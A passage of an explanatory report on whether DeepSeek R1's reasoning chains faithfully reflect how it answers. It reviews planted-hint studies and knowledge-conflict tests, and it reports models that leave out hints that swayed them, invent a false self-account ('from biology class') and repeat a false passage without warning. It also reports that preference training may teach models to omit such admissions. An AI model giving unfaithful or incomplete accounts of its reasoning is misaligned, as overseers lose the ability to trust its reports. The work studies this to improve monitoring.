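
R1 had little opportunity to do the same, because the prompt asked for a short answer in a marked field. An answer such as "The passage says Oslo, but the Arctic Circle actually crosses Norway near Saltfjellet" would have served both the editor and the driver, but the study's recall measure would have scored it the same as "Oslo".

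## How far can R1's reasoning chains be relied on?

R1 answered "Oslo" to the question about the Arctic Circle without warning that the passage might be wrong. In its reasoning chain, however, R1 wrote that it had thought Oslo was in the south of Norway. It put Oslo at about 60°N and the Arctic Circle at about 66.5°N, suggested that the passage had an error, and named Saltfjellet as the real crossing point. It then decided that the question was about the passage and wrote, "I have to go with what's written there."

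From examples like this, Marjanović and colleagues conclude that R1 recognises the conflict and explicitly chooses to follow the user's information. R1 did write about the conflict here, but it is less clear how often it does so and whether what it writes is closely related to its answer.

### What R1 wrote in other chains

When given the irrelevant passage about fjords and Vikings, R1 wrote in its chain that the answer "must come from" the passage. It found no answer there and, after some back and forth, went on to "proceed with the common answer", Saltfjellet. R1 wrote much the same rule in both Norwegian examples but followed it only with the false passage, so a rule stated in its chain does not reliably predict what it will do.

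R1's reasoning about the film reviews was stranger. In one chain, where 75% of the example labels were reversed, R1 considered whether all the labels were swapped, but rejected the idea because some examples didn't fit. It then guessed that an even number of "e"s meant "Positive" and an odd number meant "Negative". It counted two in "infectious enthusiasm", labelled "Positive", and none in "falls", labelled "Negative". Zero is even, so "falls" breaks the rule, but R1 wrote that it fits. R1 later noted that the rule worked only for some examples, but settled on it anyway because of the time it had already spent.

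In another chain at the same level of reversal, R1 noticed that some labels seemed swapped but still labelled the review by its ordinary sentiment. When every label was reversed, it worked out the swap and labelled a scathing review "Positive".

An easy way to check whether R1 really used the letter rule would be to add a neutral word with one "e" to the review. The label should flip if R1 used the rule and stay the same if it went by sentiment. Marjanović and colleagues did not run such a test.

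### What the lengths show

R1's responses averaged 199 tokens with true passages, 219 with false ones and 1,311 with irrelevant ones. Its reasoning chains for the film reviews also varied widely.

| Example labels reversed | Average chain length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 407 |
| 25% | 769 |
| 50% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 1,184 |

Marjanović and colleagues write in their introduction that R1 spends the extra computation deliberating over the user's intentions. Elsewhere they point to rumination over false or missing information and, for the reviews, to a conflict with what R1 learned in training. They inferred these explanations from the averages and from reading some of the chains.

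The review figures do support the idea that the labels conflicted with R1's stored knowledge. A set with every label reversed is as consistent as one with none reversed, yet its chains were nearly three times as long. Sets with 25% and 75% of labels reversed are equally mixed, yet the chains were about three times as long at 75% as at 25%. Inconsistent examples alone can't explain these differences, so R1 must have written more because the labels contradicted their usual meaning. That doesn't show that R1 was deliberating over the user's intentions. The letter-counting chain looks more like a search for a pattern.

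The average chain lengths for true and false passages give less support for relying on the chains. R1's chain about veins runs to about 230 words with the false passage, even with parts cut for print, and about 150 with the true one. A difference that large on every question would have raised the average by at least 80 tokens, but it rose by only 21. R1 probably either dealt with most conflicts in a few words or often didn't mention them. In some cases it may have had no stored answer for the passage to contradict. Marjanović and colleagues don't report how many chains acknowledged a conflict, so it's unclear whether the two printed examples are typical.

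The much longer responses to irrelevant passages may be partly due to the prompt, since judging whether an answer can be inferred from a passage takes more work than copying a name.

### What a reader gains from the chain

A chain can be useful without being a complete record of how R1 reached its answer. A company that uses R1 to answer questions from its documents could search the chains for statements that a passage is wrong, and have a person check the source. This would have caught the errors about Oslo and veins, which don't show in R1's answers.

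In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option, then searched their chains and answers for words connected with each hint. R1 used such words in 95.5% of its chains and 72.5% of its answers. The gap was much wider for some newer models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains and none of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned it in 97.8% of its chains and 5.3% of its answers. However, a keyword match shows only that a model mentioned the hint, and it may have done so to reject it.

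R1's fairly high figure for answers also suggests that the model might have added a warning about Oslo if the prompt hadn't required a short answer.

### Did the deliberation produce the answer?

V3 repeated the false answer just as often as R1, without a separate reasoning chain. So R1 might have answered "Oslo" whatever its chain contained. The equal rates don't prove this, because two models can reach the same rate in different ways, but they can be explained without R1's deliberation. A test would be to cut R1's chain off before it first expresses doubt and make it answer immediately. If it still answered "Oslo", the later weighing of passage against memory would have made no difference to the answer.

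Some of what R1 writes about itself can't be true. In the chain about veins, it writes that it remembers the difference between veins and arteries "from biology class". R1 never took a biology class, though many of the people whose writing it learned from did. This shows that R1 can write a plausible but false account of its own thinking, though it doesn't discredit the rest of the chain.

Marjanović and colleagues also doubt how far R1's chains can be relied on. They found cases in which the answer didn't follow from the chain, though these came from other tasks, in which R1 drew pictures out of text characters and simulated physical events. They found that R1 often went back to claims it had just declared settled, so its expressions of confidence didn't match what it did next. They write that it is unclear how R1 arrives at a final answer when parts of its chain contradict each other, as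 they do in a knowledge conflict. The chain about Norway, for example, supports both "Oslo" and "Saltfjellet".

### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, but they can introduce a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful reasoning chain should mention the hint.

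Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with seven kinds of cue on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. R1 changed its answer only 1.3% of the time after a neutral change of wording, so chance explains few of the switches seen with cues. GPT-4o judged whether a chain described the cue's effect on the answer, and repeating the cue did not count.

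| Cue | R1 switched its answer | R1 acknowledged the cue after switching | V3 acknowledged the cue after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 18.7% | 59.4% | 6.5% |
| A long argument for one option | 10.5% | 34.1% | 0% |
| An earlier example with the wrong label | 9.5% | 25.4% | 0% |
| A black square beside one option | 12.9% | 25.2% | 0.8% |
| A white square beside one option | 8.2% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
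| An answer inserted as the model's own | 9.2% | 6.4% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |

The 59% that Chua and Evans report in their abstract applies only to the professor cue. The cues most like the knowledge-conflict experiments are the long argument, which resembles a false passage, and the wrongly labelled example. R1 acknowledged the argument in about a third of cases and the example in about a quarter. But those prompts included instructions not to be biased by the cue, so R1 could not acknowledge its influence without admitting that it had failed to follow them. Marjanović and colleagues told R1 to answer from the passage, so it had no such reason to omit the passage's influence.

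R1 also credited cues that had not changed its answer. When its chain credited the professor, the cue had changed the answer 63% of the time. When it credited the long argument, the figure was 39%, so in most of those cases R1 would have given the same answer without the argument.

R1 still did far better than V3. Chua and Evans suggest that conventional training on human preferences teaches models to omit such admissions, whereas R1's main reinforcement learning scored only the final answer and the format. To test part of this, they had GPT-4o rate R1 responses that reached the same answer with and without acknowledging the professor. Excluding ties, the response without the acknowledgement scored higher in 74% of pairs, with a margin of 17 points. This evidence is indirect because they used GPT-4o in place of the systems that companies train with.

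Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at every response, not only those in which the answer changed. They used 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Their strong hint was a note, supposedly from a developer, saying that the correct answer was A. This was true for 146 puzzles and false for 299. R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where the note was false (94.6%) and in only 2 of the 146 where it was true (1.4%).

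R1's reasoning chains are not necessarily unfaithful when they don't mention correct hints. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without any hint, so it usually didn't need one. Cornish and Rogers reply that R1 must still have chosen to ignore the hint, and that a faithful chain would record that choice. This is a demanding standard, since people explaining a decision also leave out information that didn't affect it.

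The evidence on rechecking is more convincing. Without a note in the prompt, R1 double-checked its work or considered alternatives in about 62% of chains. When a note confirmed the right answer, this fell to 45%, though R1 almost never mentioned the note. However, the researchers identified rechecking from the wording of the chains, so they can't tell whether R1 checked less or only wrote less about it.

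They ran the model on their own hardware with a context of only 4,096 tokens, and don't say how large the model was. It may have been one of the smaller distilled models, which Chua and Evans found tended to acknowledge cues less often than R1.

### Why the figures differ

The most widely quoted figure for R1 comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint and got much higher rates.

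| Study | Hint | Responses counted | R1's rate of acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | Answer switched | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds | Hint influenced the answer | 39% |
| Young, single judge | Same kinds, worded more openly | Answer switched | 74.8% |
| Young, keywords and a panel | Same kinds, worded more openly | Answer switched | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Developer's note, wrong | All | 94.6% |
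| Cornish and Rogers | Developer's note, wrong | Answer switched to the hint | 30 of 31 |
| Cornish and Rogers | Developer's note, right | All | 1.4% |

Young's two figures for R1 come from the same chains, so the 20-point gap between them is due to scoring alone. In one method, a chain passed if it contained a telltale phrase, and a panel of three models judged the rest. In the other, a chain passed only if Claude Sonnet 4 found that the answer depended on the hint. The results differed most for hints that appealed to an expert's opinion, where the average pass rate across all the models was 97.3% by the first method and 53.9% by the second. Models evidently mention the expert nearly every time but often don't attribute their answer to the expert.

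The wording of the hints matters too. Young's were more explicit than Anthropic's, and one included a direct instruction to use the information. Young adds that the version of R1 on the hosting service may have changed since the earlier study.

R1 may have acknowledged the developer's note so often in the puzzles because they were easy for it. Cornish and Rogers note that both earlier studies found less acknowledgement on harder questions. In the puzzles, R1 had nearly always worked out the right order before it considered the note, so a wrong note contradicted a firm conclusion and was hard to ignore. On a difficult question, a hint can lead R1 to favour one option without contradicting anything it has written.

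Not all newer models do better than R1. By the stricter of Young's methods, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints 89.9% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 84.9%, but Qwen3.5-27B did so only 68.3% of the time and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash 39.7%. The number of parameters a model uses at a time explained almost none of the variation.

### When R1 mentions no conflict

The puzzle results suggest that R1 is most likely to mention a false passage when it can reliably recall the right answer, as it did with Oslo. When its recall is shaky, it may adopt the passage's answer without comment. If a chain mentions no conflict, a reader therefore can't tell whether the passage is true, whether R1 learned too little in training to detect an error, or whether R1 followed the passage over what it had learned and left this out of the chain.

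How reassuring the silence should be depends on how often R1 speaks up. Suppose a fraction *f* of passages are false, and R1 flags a fraction *m* of the false ones and none of the true ones. The chance that an unflagged passage is false is then

f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)]

If one passage in ten is false and R1 flags 95% of the false ones, an unflagged passage has about a 0.6% chance of being false. If R1 flags only 25%, the chance is 7.7%, only slightly below the original 10%. The hint experiments include figures close to both flagging rates, but none of them directly measured how often R1 flags false passages.

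R1 may also flag true passages, since it so readily writes "Wait" and doubts itself. People would soon ignore a check that raised too many false alarms. Marjanović and colleagues have released their model outputs, so it should be possible to estimate how often R1 objects to false passages and how often to true ones.
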